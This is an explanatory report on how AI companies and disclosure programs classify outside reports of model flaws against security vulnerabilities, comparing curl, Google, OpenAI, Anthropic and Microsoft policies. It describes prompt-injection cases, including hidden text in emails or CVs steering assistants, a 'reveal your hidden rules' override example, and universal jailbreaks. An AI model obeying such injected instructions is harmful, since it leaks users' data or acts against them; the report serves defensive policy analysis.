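# How AI companies separate model-behavior flaws from security vulnerabilities in outside reports

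## How flaw reports are handled, and what language models change

Software makers learn about many of their products' flaws from outsiders such as independent researchers, customers and academics. They usually handle these reports through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and the public hears about the flaw once people can do something about it. AI companies use the same procedure, but they also receive reports that a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text) wrote or did something its developer did not want. The company then has to decide whether the report describes a security vulnerability, a flaw in the model's behavior, or nothing that needs action.

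A security vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data. Confidentiality means only authorized people can read the data. Integrity means nobody can alter data, or what a program does, without permission. Availability means the system works when its users need it. A model-behavior flaw is an output or action that the model's developer did not want, whether or not it crosses a security boundary. A chatbot that invents a court case has only a behavior flaw, but one that sends a user's private files to a stranger has, on most accounts, a vulnerability as well.

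### One flaw, from report to publication

The free program curl moves data between computers over the internet, and many applications contain its code. On December 9, 2025, a person using the name anonymous237 reported that curl could send a login token to the wrong server. Anyone who has such a token can use it to gain the access it grants. According to the project's public advisory, *CVE-2025-14524* (2026), the leak could happen when a web server redirected curl to an address that used one of four mail or directory protocols. It affected only people who logged in with these tokens and had enabled such redirects, which the project called "a highly unusual combination".

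The report arrived through HackerOne, a company that runs reporting platforms, where only the reporter and curl's security team could see it. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, the project's lead developer, describes what happens next. Someone on the team, which then had seven experienced maintainers, acknowledges the report within an hour on average, without committing the team to anything. The team then checks the claim by questioning the reporter and running any code supplied to reproduce the flaw. This takes hours or days, and most reports turn out not to describe a vulnerability. Some of these describe real bugs with no security consequence, which move to curl's public bug tracker. By September 2025 the project had received almost 600 reports in a little over six years, and Stenberg counted about eighty confirmed vulnerabilities over roughly the last five.

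Once the team accepts a report, the team and the reporter settle on a severity of low, medium, high or critical. The token leak was rated low. Many organizations also use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns answers to a fixed set of questions into a score from 0 to 10. The questions include whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, whether the victim has to do something first, and how much confidentiality, integrity or availability is lost. Organizations with the same facts can still reach different severities, as they did for the token leak. OSV's *CVE-2025-14524* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives the leak 5.3, or medium, with a high loss of confidentiality and none of integrity or availability. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-14524* (2026) shows the same score, but the makers of Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, gave the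 flaw low priority because curl's developers had rated it low. The curl project publishes no CVSS scores and calls the method "a broken system".

Stenberg wrote the patch. For flaws of low or medium severity, the team normally added the fix to curl's public code without mentioning security, so that testing could start openly. It held back fixes for more serious flaws until about 48 hours before a release.

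The flaw also needed a CVE, a public identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list that lets everybody confirm they are discussing the same vulnerability. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out at a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July that these identifiers don't show which flaws to fix first. The program authorizes some organizations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, to issue identifiers for their own products. The curl project is one of them, and it issued CVE-2025-14524 itself. On December 30 it warned the distributors of open-source operating systems, and on January 7, 2026, 29 days after the report, it released the corrected version and the advisory together. The reporter could then claim a reward, which curl lists as $505.

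One small group made almost every decision in this story, which is normal. In *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, the vendor validates reports, ranks them and prepares patches. The reporter confirms that the fix works, and whoever runs the software decides which fixes to install first. An outside coordinator can join when a flaw affects many vendors, or when the reporter and vendor are in dispute.

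The vendor judges its own product, and a reporter who disagrees has limited recourse. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the first opportunity to assign an identifier to the authority whose scope best fits the flaw, often the product's maker. If the flaw is already public and that authority declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide for itself. If the flaw is still private and the authority sees no vulnerability, the reporter has to open a dispute.

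### Payment and legal protection

A bug bounty program pays outsiders for valid reports. A vulnerability disclosure program accepts reports under stated rules, usually without payment. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI companies in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*. They found that 40% ran a bounty, 16% ran an unpaid program, and 36% had no public channel for reports.

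The curl project ended its bug bounty on January 31, 2026, in what Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) calls "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting". It now asks people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. A token leak reported today would earn no money and get little secrecy, but it would still be a vulnerability.

Reporters also worry about the law, since probing someone else's system without permission can be a crime. A safe harbor is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow a program's rules. The February 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* makes that promise to people who act in good faith, exploit a flaw no further than needed to prove it exists, and keep none of the data they come across. Anthropic alone decides who qualifies. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbor terms in 67% of the policies that mention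 AI, compared with 18% of those that do not.

### What the procedure assumes

The token leak was relatively easy to handle. The project could identify the single code change that had introduced it, anyone who set up the same conditions could reproduce it, and its owner could patch it and then check that the leak had stopped. The CVE rules rely on these properties. Numbering authorities distinguish one vulnerability from another partly by whether each is "independently fixable". Flaws in ordinary software do not always have these properties, since some depend on split-second timing and many products contain parts from several makers. Flaws in language models usually lack at least one of them.

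A language model can give different answers to the same question because it computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is and then draws one, a process called sampling. In practice, some chance remains even when a setting called temperature is turned down to zero. That setting should remove chance by making the system always take the most probable token.

Somebody checking a report can enter exactly the reporter's text and get a different answer, even though nobody has changed anything. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains how this happens. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size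 of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The resulting tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. The post also explains how to make the calculations independent of batch size, but whoever runs the server has to choose to do this. One failed attempt to reproduce a reported behavior is therefore weak evidence about whether it is real, and working out how many attempts would be enough requires statistics.

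Flaws in a model's behavior are also hard to patch because nobody wrote the behavior. Training adjusts the model's weights, a huge set of numbers, until the outputs suit the developer. Piao and colleagues write that attacks on such systems exploit learned patterns "rather than instructions explicitly written by humans", so there is usually no faulty line of code to fix. A developer can train the model further, put a filter around it or reword its standing instructions. Any of these may make the bad output much rarer, but a clean test afterwards does not show that no wording can still produce it. It is also hard to tell where one flaw ends and the next begins. Two quite different requests that produce the same forbidden answer could count as one flaw or two.

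The chip maker NVIDIA argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that CVEs should be reserved for "discrete, fixable weaknesses." It places nearly all of these in the software around a model, reasoning that a model under attack is still working as trained. It allows one possible exception, for a model that someone has deliberately sabotaged through its training data, because the bad weights are then a specific file that people can track.

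### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

These two terms name different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A jailbreak is input a user gives a model to make it do something its safeguards should prevent. For example, if a developer trains a homework helper never to swear and a teenager talks it into swearing, the teenager gets the output they wanted, against the developer's wishes.

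Prompt injection is possible because developers who build applications on top of models join their own instructions and somebody else's text into a single prompt, and rely on the model to follow only their instructions. In direct prompt injection, the user types in a rogue instruction. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions and reveal its hidden rules. In indirect prompt injection, the rogue instruction is in material that the model reads on the user's behalf. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the hypothetical example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV asking for approval, and the tool treats it as an instruction, which the recruiter may never find out.

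The terms overlap. A direct injection is also a jailbreak if the user extracts something that the model's safeguards should have withheld. CIRCL's copy of the *Common Weakness Enumeration*, the standard catalog of software weaknesses, has an entry for prompt injection, with a caution that jailbreaks and indirect injection may have a different root cause. Who the victim is matters a good deal for triage, the work of checking a report, classifying it, rating it and sending it to a team that can act. In an indirect injection, the attacker and the victim are different people, a pattern that security teams know well. The homework helper that swears, by contrast, has not leaked data, altered data or gone offline.

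Prompt injection is hard to fix because instructions and data share one channel. David C compares it with SQL injection, an attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C thinks it very possible that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, and advises builders to limit the damage instead. While an assistant is reading email from strangers, it should not have any permissions that its builder would refuse to give those strangers.

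That advice means fixing the application rather than the model, and the application may belong to somebody else. One product can combine a model from one company, an application from a second, and connections to email or calendars from several more. If an assistant obeys a hidden line in an email and forwards a private document, the model followed the line, the application gave it access to the document, and the email connection supplied the message, so each maker can blame another. The minutes of the CVE Board, which governs the CVE list, record the view that most such issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models. That distinction is of limited help, because the same company often makes both. Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA told the CVE forum in July 2026 that even inside a single company, finding the right engineering team for a report can be difficult when volumes are high.

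### Which reports count

The CVE rules leave much room for disagreement about which model flaws count as vulnerabilities. They define a vulnerability to include "conditions or behaviors" that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an implicit one, which could cover much of what models do. Numbering authorities may not decide a case solely on the basis that the technology is AI, and they should assign an identifier when they cannot reach a clear decision. But they should not normally count the ability to get around "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, a description that fits many model safeguards. A survey by the program's AI working group on which AI cases deserve a CVE produced "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025).

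AI companies still have to decide which flaws to handle as security vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVEs for technical vulnerabilities but excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations (confident false statements by a model) from that policy and asks people to report them through other channels. Anthropic's February 2025 policy also excludes "content issues with model prompts and responses" and gives a separate email address for jailbreaks. Across the industry, Piao and colleagues found that policies treated traditional security flaws as in scope 90% of the time, prompt injection 71%, jailbreaks 27% and hallucinations 17%.

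A flaw accepted as a vulnerability may bring its reporter money, credit and legal protection, and may bring users a public notice, but it does not always bring all of these. The curl project no longer pays for reports. OpenAI generally reserves no CVE for a flaw on its own servers, even when the flaw is real. Anthropic promises safe harbor for research that follows a policy whose scope excludes adversarial testing of its models. A person who reports a jailbreak therefore cannot be certain that the promise applies, even though the company asks for such reports. A company that receives a flaw report must decide both whether the flaw is a vulnerability and which of these consequences should follow from that decision.

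## The case for keeping model behavior out of security programs

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all pay outsiders for security flaws, but none accepts ordinary jailbreaks in its security program. They argue that a bug bounty depends on a few simple steps, such as rating a flaw, paying the first person to report it and then fixing it, and that these steps go wrong when the flaw is in what a model writes. None of them argues that jailbreaks are harmless.

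### The companies' reasons

When Google (2023) first set rules for rewarding reports of flaws in its generative AI products, it declined to pay for harmful results that people could already get with other tools, such as an answer to a harmful question when that answer was already online. It also excluded jailbreaks, and fourteen months later two Google employees, Brown and Jaycox (2024), gave three reasons for that exclusion in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*.

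A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the user who performs it, so its impact on users is hard to assess. The team triaging the curl flaw could ask whose token leaked and what a thief could do with it, but a team triaging the swearing homework helper has little to rate.

Duplicates are another difficulty, because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw and so has to tell when two reports describe the same one. If it treats two differently worded prompts that produce the same result as one flaw, the later reporter gets no reward for what may be original work. If it treats them as two, anyone can reword a known jailbreak and claim another reward.

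Finally, a model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, and Brown and Jaycox thought that fully stopping them might be infeasible. A company that pays for a flaw in ordinary software usually ends up with one fewer flaw. But if jailbreaks never run out, the company could pay for them for years and still have a model about as easy to jailbreak as before.

Google kept this position in October 2025, when it launched a separate reward program for AI. Its managers admitted that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The new rules excluded jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues (roughly, cases where a model's aims or conduct differ from what its developer intended). In a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google said it did not consider a reward program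 "the right format for addressing content-related issues". It said the program was meant to get security and abuse reports to Google directly and to reward them promptly. Google still pays up to $20,000 for an attack on an AI product that changes a victim's account or data, so a report that involves a model can qualify.

OpenAI had taken a similar line in 2023, when it opened its bug bounty on Bugcrowd, another company that runs reporting platforms. It wrote in the program's rules that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and that dealing with them often takes substantial research. TechTarget quoted this rule at the launch, and it was still on the program's page in July 2024. OpenAI would not pay for getting the model to say bad things, explain how to do them or write malicious code. It also would not pay for hallucinations in which the model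 appears to give away secrets or simulates a computer running code. A model can invent a password that looks real, and a reporter who believes it will then report a break-in that never happened.

The rule had one exception, for a prompt or response with "an additional directly verifiable security impact" on a service the bounty covered. For example, a report of a conversation that exposed a real password from OpenAI's servers would presumably have counted.

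Part of that rule no longer applies. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a second bounty, for safety and abuse risks that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. General jailbreaks remain excluded, but OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The 2023 objection has become an entry requirement, because these flaws must have a specific fix to be eligible for payment.

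Under the version of its public bounty policy dated May 7, 2026, Anthropic seeks reports of vulnerabilities in "our infrastructure and code". Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations are out of scope, and Anthropic asks people to email them to a separate address. On the same day, Anthropic closed an older disclosure program to new reports. That program had similar exclusions, so they stayed roughly the same after the two programs merged.

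### Harm outside the session

Google's point about the user's own session holds for the homework helper, but it is much weaker when the answer helps the user hurt somebody else. If a model explains how to make a weapon, the only person in the session is the one who wanted the explanation, and the victims may never have used the product. Brown and Jaycox granted that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects" on AI systems. Anthropic asks the public to report certain jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats, which suggests that it doesn't think the harm is limited to the session.

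In June 2026, after a report of a jailbreak, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government had learned of a way around a model's safeguards. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that Anthropic classed this as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Because the shutdown resulted from the government's order, it is not evidence that the jailbreak itself hurt anyone. But the government apparently considered the flaw a threat to national security, while Anthropic considered it narrow.

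Defenders of the exclusion can reply that a jailbroken answer is often no worse than what a search engine would find, which was part of Google's thinking in 2023. They can also point out that companies pursue dangerous users by other means. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI as looking for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". Anthropic's *Security* page carries a September 2026 report on operations that the company's threat intelligence team had disrupted over the previous eight months. If misuse depends mainly on who is using the model and why, a bug report about one conversation does little to prevent it.

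Closing accounts works best against people who come back day after day, and less well against someone who needs a single dangerous answer, because that person still has the answer after the company closes the account.

Still, Brown and Jaycox claimed only that the impact is hard to assess, and third-party harm makes it harder. On a strict reading of the CVSS questions, a homework helper that swears and a model that explains how to make nerve gas both score zero for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, so a security team cannot use that scale to rank them. To rank the nerve gas case properly, the company needs someone who can tell whether the chemistry is right.

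### Duplicates and the endless supply

Ordinary security programs get duplicate reports too, and AI is making them more common. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) links the shorter deadline, due in 2027, to the growing chance that different people will find the same flaw. Anthropic's bounty program has simple rules for duplicates. It pays for the first report that its staff can fully reproduce, and it pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying issue.

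Those rules are hard to apply to jailbreaks. Two reports of curl's token leak would have led to the same code, and one patch would have resolved both. Whether two jailbreaks share an underlying issue depends on what the company takes that issue to be. If it is that training teaches a model to refuse most harmful requests but not all of them, every jailbreak of that model has the same cause, and the company owes one bounty for all of them. The company would owe a bounty for every paraphrase if the issue is the particular wording. A workable rule would have to group jailbreaks somewhere between these extremes. Google planned in December 2024 to give researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to group them, so it evidently thought the problem might be solvable.

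Attacks that don't involve language models can also have endless variations. Nobody can list every email that might trick an employee into giving up a password, or every way to flood a server with traffic. Anthropic excludes both from its public bounty, as social engineering and denial of service. It gives no reason, but the exclusions fit the argument about jailbreaks, since a reporter could keep producing new examples of either almost indefinitely.

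Another part of the same policy is evidence against this argument. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shows a dialog asking the user for permission to run a command, and Anthropic has been working on a broader fix for vulnerabilities that bypass it. In the meantime, the company kept these flaws in the bounty and still welcomed reports, but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates if the broader fix would cover them. A security program can evidently handle a flaw that keeps appearing in new forms, at least when the engineers expect one redesign to fix most of them.

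Nobody has a redesign like that for jailbreaks. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. A universal jailbreak works across many prohibited requests, so it is a more serious failure than one lucky wording. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* paraphrases Anthropic's view in June that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks. On present evidence, a company would be unwise to plan for the supply of jailbreaks to run out, although this doesn't prove that the supply is infinite.

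### Whether a company can fix a jailbreak

OpenAI's claim that model safety issues cannot be "directly fixed" has held up less well. From May to August 2025, the UK institute probed prototypes of OpenAI's systems, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute tested them again. OpenAI triaged more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from this work, and some led to engineering fixes in its products. An outsider can therefore find a specific weakness in a model's safeguards that the company can address.

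It took a lot of effort, though. The two teams met about once a week, the institute worked directly with OpenAI's technical staff, and OpenAI built special configurations for the tests. This was closer to the "broader approach" OpenAI had asked for in 2023 than to a queue of reports from strangers. The institute's quick success against GPT-5.5 came the following year, so the earlier fixes had not stopped jailbreaks in general.

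By December 2024, Google had received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products. The product team had acted on about one in six, much the same rate as in the rest of Google's reward program, so flaws in AI products are worth a security team's time. But the figure is poor evidence about jailbreaks, because Google had excluded them from the beginning.

Some fixes would also damage the product. In the dispute over Fable 5, Willison (2026) quoted an argument that the prompts had worked because they were the kind of request people make when defending software. According to that argument, the ability to answer such requests "cannot be removed without making the model worse at fixing bugs". The curl project, by contrast, could stop curl from sending tokens to the wrong server without removing anything users needed.

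The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has nevertheless treated jailbreaks much as it treats other flaws. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) is a numbered vulnerability note, like those it publishes for ordinary software, about two jailbreaks that affected several companies' services. The jailbreaks were discrete enough to catalog, but it is less clear whether they were discrete enough to fix permanently. In iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, a researcher who had worked with CERT staff describes reporting two jailbreaks to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". Shortly before the company's stock market listing, the researcher retested one, which has the same name as a jailbreak in the CERT note, and found that exactly the same prompts still worked.

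If that account is right, it can support either side. Given OpenAI's rule, one would expect a fix not to last. But the researcher complains that even the crudest blocklist would have caught prompts that Anthropic already had. A blocklist would not have stopped reworded versions, but the lack of one would suggest that nobody had tried very hard to fix the problem.

### Where the excluded reports go

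Google's "wrong format" argument holds up against most of these objections. A company could accept that jailbreaks do harm and that it can classify them and fix some of them, yet still want the reports to go to the people who train the model. OpenAI gave this reason in its original policy, telling people who report problems that its researchers could use reports sent to the right place to improve the model. The argument depends on somebody reading those reports and acting on them, and the companies promise much less here than they do for security flaws.

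In its bug bounty program, OpenAI promised security reporters a prompt first response, an explanation if it lowered a report's priority, and timely repairs. It also promised credit to the first person whose report led to a change in code or configuration. It directed people with model issues to a web form. They got safe harbor if they followed the policy, and OpenAI said it might reward some academic research, but it didn't specifically promise to answer the form. On a related feedback form, OpenAI tells users that their submissions help its research team and that they agree to let it use those submissions in training. A third form, *Report Content*, is for illegal content and policy violations. In *About Jailbreaks/Safety Bypasses reports*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that people who send comprehensive reports will probably never hear back. The user suggested standard replies,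 such as telling the reporter that the issue was a duplicate. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but standard replies would be an easy remedy.

Google sends reports about content to the feedback tools inside its products. This helps staff reproduce the behavior, because such a report should include the model, the context and other details they need. Google does not pay for these reports through its AI reward program. Brown and Jaycox describe its policy on flaws that do belong in its reward programs, including AI flaws, as "we buy bugs, not silence". Google asks for reasonable notice before publication and otherwise leaves the reporter free to publish.

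Anthropic accepts jailbreak reports through several channels. Its bounty policy gives one email address for them, and a list of its voluntary commitments gives another. Anthropic also has a public form, described in its *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, but only for universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. A person with a narrower jailbreak has to use email. In the bounty policy, Anthropic commits to acknowledging reports of potential vulnerabilities within three business days and to making its best efforts to keep reporters informed. It makes no such commitment in the paragraph about jailbreaks, though it does ask for enough detail to replicate the problem.

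The rules on publication differ even more. Anthropic supports the right of people in its public bounty to disclose the vulnerabilities they find, if they agree on the timing with the company. It also runs a separate program, open by application, that pays for some universal jailbreaks. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after Anthropic has resolved it. Caution is reasonable because a published jailbreak may work again with slightly different wording. But the same rule prevents participants from showing the public that a "resolved" jailbreak still works. The researcher in iGuRu.gr's story went public after getting no answer from Anthropic.

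## The case for judging a report by the harm it allows

Google left jailbreaks out of its reward program partly because it was hard to say whom they hurt, but some reports about models have an obvious victim. A customer whose private messages are stolen has lost the same thing whether the attacker exploited a database with a malformed request or an assistant with a sentence in an email. On this view, a flaw is a vulnerability if it lets an attacker read another person's data, change it or act in that person's name, whatever its cause. If the attacker can only change what the model writes, the report should be handled through a different channel.

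Security teams already rate ordinary software in a similar way. CVSS scores depend on what an attacker can gain and how easily. Someone who stole a token that curl sent could have done just as much damage if a language model had sent it instead. 0DIN, a bug bounty program for generative AI, applies the same test to applications built on models. Under its *Program Scope*, a prompt injection is an application flaw if it lets the attacker read, write or execute something without authorization. If it affects only the model's output, 0DIN files it under models, where it can still earn a reward. So a company can use the test to sort reports without rejecting any of them.

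Judging a report by harm addresses one difficulty that Brown and Jaycox described, because a triage team can ask whose data leaked and how sensitive it was. It helps less with duplicates, since an attacker can word a hidden instruction in as many ways as a jailbreak. But the wording matters much less if a company can block the harm by limiting the assistant's permissions, as David C advises.

### Microsoft's ratings

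Microsoft has published an unusually explicit version of this rule. In the severity table that was online in June 2026, Microsoft puts prompt injection under "inference manipulation", which covers attacks that change a model's response to a particular request without changing the model. The rating depends on what the attacker gains:

- If the attacker can steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything, the flaw is Critical. People call this a zero-click attack.
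- If the attacker can do the same things but the user has to click at least once, the flaw is Important, one level lower.
- If the attacker can only influence the output, the table gives no severity, and Microsoft assesses content-related issues separately.

A required click lowers the rating because the attack fails against anyone who doesn't click. Microsoft treats these ratings as guidelines and also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit.

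The same ratings apply to input perturbation, in which an attacker slightly alters a valid input, such as a picture, so that the model misreads it. Altering a picture is a different technique from hiding a sentence in an email, but Microsoft rates either one Critical if it lets someone steal another user's data without that user clicking anything. Microsoft has a separate scale for information that someone infers from a model's answers, based on how confidential the information is.

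Microsoft used to count more kinds of harm. It explained its original ratings in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). Getting text into a prompt counted as a vulnerability only if the text substantially changed what the model did. Even then, the flaw was out of scope if only the attacker saw the result. Microsoft rated a manipulated response as more severe if other users saw it directly or if it fed into decisions affecting them.

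Hidden text in a stranger's email could make an assistant show its user a false summary. Under Microsoft's 2023 reasoning, this could be a vulnerability because the attacker changed what someone else saw. In the 2026 table, it has no severity unless the attacker also gets data or performs an action. Microsoft still judges reports by harm, but fewer harms now count toward a security rating.

Microsoft decides whether a content-related issue is in scope for investigation by considering how deep the model's response goes, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the system.

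### Google's categories

The AI reward program Google launched in October 2025 covers flaws in which interaction with a language model or other generative AI system is "an integral part", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. So the cause of a flaw still determines which program handles it, but whether it qualifies depends mostly on its effect.

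According to TechRadar, the eight categories are coded S1, S2 and A1 to A6, with S1 the most serious. The table below lists six of them beside the closest rule from 2023. The category descriptions come from SecurityWeek and Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs*.

| Category in 2025 | What the attack does | Closest rule in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data, with a clear security impact | Accepted prompt injections that victims could not see and that changed their account or assets |
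| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks sensitive information without the user's approval | Accepted extraction of sensitive training data, but had no specific rule for a user's own files or messages |
| Phishing enablement | Persistently inserts web code that other users see on a Google-branded site, without a warning that a user supplied it | No specific rule |
| Model theft | Extracts a model's parameters | Accepted extraction of the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model |
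| Context manipulation | Persistently manipulates a victim's AI environment without much action by the victim | Accepted tampering with training data, if the model's output then changed a victim's account or data |
| Access control bypass | Gets data out of resources that should be closed to the attacker | No specific rule |

The other two categories cover turning on server-side features without authorization and causing a persistent denial of service.

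In 2023 Google sorted reports by type of attack, such as prompt attacks or model theft, but within each type, whether a report counted often depended on the attack's effect. For example, a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave on a particular input) counted only if the model's output changed a victim's account or data. An input that made a model misclassify something counted if the mistake defeated a security control.

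Those rules did not suit leaks well. An attacker who uses a prompt injection to copy someone's email doesn't change the account, so the rule on changed accounts would not obviously apply. The reporter would have had to rely on a general provision for anything that clearly met the program's standards for a security or abuse issue. The 2025 rules have a category specifically for this harm.

Press accounts disagree about whether Google's bug bounty program covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek lists it as out of scope, while TechRadar includes it among the flaws that Google rewards. They may both be right, because Google apparently excludes prompt injection as a technique but accepts reports of some of the harms it can cause. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples of qualifying bugs. One is an indirect injection that makes Google Home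 unlock a door, and the other is an injection that summarizes all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

The new program also made it less important to decide whether a harmful AI flaw is a security problem or an abuse problem. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI reports before the change, describe a security vulnerability as a loophole that needs a fix, while an abuse risk is often part of a feature that Google wants to keep. For example, importing contacts helps people find friends on an app, but a spammer could use unlimited lookups to build a database of users. Google rated abuse risks by impact and probability, and it lowered the probability if the attacker first needed something such as access to the victim's device, much as Microsoft lowers a rating when an attack requires a click.

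A single panel now reviews AI reports and pays the highest reward available under either the security or the abuse table, so people who report a harmful flaw lose no money by filing it under the wrong category.

### One email under four policies

Suppose an attacker sends an email with hidden text that an AI assistant can read but the recipient can't see. When the recipient asks the assistant to summarize the email, the assistant follows the instructions in the hidden text. It might write a misleading summary, leak private data after the recipient clicks something, or leak the data without a click. The table shows how each company's published wording would apply to these outcomes if the assistant were that company's product.

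| Result | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading summary | No severity; open whether it is in scope as a content issue | Content issue, for product feedback | Probably excluded; open if it could cause real harm | Out of scope |
| Leak after a click | Important | Sensitive data exfiltration; open if the click counts as approval | Safety bounty, if the attack is reliable; open whether the assistant counts as an agent | Open |
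| Leak with no click | Critical; open whether asking for the summary counts as interaction | Sensitive data exfiltration | Same as for a leak after a click | Open |

Microsoft's wording resolves most of the example, but for the leaks it is unclear whether the recipient's request for a summary counts as "user interaction." If it does, the leak with no click drops from Critical to Important. The phrase "zero click" suggests that it doesn't, since the recipient was using the assistant normally and did nothing else to help the attacker.

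The misleading summary is harder to classify. Microsoft's nearest content category, Information Integrity, covers false or misleading content "created with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding". The attacker meant to deceive the recipient, but a summary that only one person reads would not fit if the deception has to concern public understanding. Microsoft could still accept the report, because it says its categories are not exhaustive.

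Under Google's rules, the leak with no click closely matches the company's own example of a stolen email summary. How the leak after a click is classified depends on what counts as the user's approval. Clicking an ordinary-looking link is hardly agreement to hand over a mailbox, but accepting a dialog that names the data and its destination may be. The misleading summary looks like a content issue. That could change if the hidden text had a lasting effect on the assistant, such as distorting every later summary, because Google puts persistent manipulation in its own category.

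OpenAI's safety bounty covers text from an attacker that hijacks "a victim's agent" at least half the time and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. Clicks don't affect eligibility, so both leaks get the same answer. OpenAI's examples of agents are its browser, ChatGPT Agent and similar products, so an assistant that does little more than summarize email might not qualify. OpenAI may also move reports between this program and its security bounty, depending on scope and which team owns the problem, so the leak could end up in either.

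The misleading summary is harder to classify under OpenAI's rules than under Google's. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes content-policy bypasses with no demonstrable safety or abuse impact, but it can accept other potentially harmful actions by an agent if the harm is plausible and material. A summary that persuades someone to pay a criminal might qualify if OpenAI regards writing it as an action, but one that gives the wrong meeting time probably would not.

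Anthropic's answer on the leaks is the least certain. Its bounty policy covers infrastructure and code but not model responses, and does not mention prompt injection. The misleading summary is a model response, so the policy excludes it. A leak involves both model behavior and code, because the model followed the hidden text and the software around it let the data leave. Anthropic could therefore classify the report either way without contradicting its policy.

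Other parts of the policy don't settle whether Anthropic would accept a report about a leak. Anthropic accepts reports about getting past the permission dialog in Claude Code, which suggests that it would also accept one about a leak that got past a similar safeguard. But if a user turns on the mode that lets Claude Code edit files without asking, and other software on the machine then runs one of those files, Anthropic considers this the user's responsibility. The policy also excludes social engineering, and Anthropic might apply that exclusion to a leak that depends on tricking the recipient into clicking.

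A reporter with a zero-click leak could therefore expect the highest rating at Microsoft, but could not tell from Anthropic's policy whether the report was in scope, though Anthropic might still accept it. When a policy divides reports by which part of the system failed, it is unclear how to classify a leak caused by a model and its surrounding software together. A company that judges reports by harm can classify the leak before anyone determines which part failed.

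### Harm that leaves every account intact

The main objection to this approach is that it misses harm to people outside the product, such as the victims of a weapon that a model helped somebody make. A more ordinary case is David C's example of a CV with a hidden line that fools a recruiter's tool. No data leaks and nobody's account changes, but a better candidate may lose the job.

The older rules covered the CV somewhat better. In 2023 Google accepted prompt injections into tools whose responses people used to make decisions that directly affected "victim users". The recruiter would presumably count as a victim user, even if the rejected candidate did not. None of the 2025 categories clearly covers the case. Microsoft would now give it no security severity unless the hidden line also gave the candidate access to data or privileged actions.

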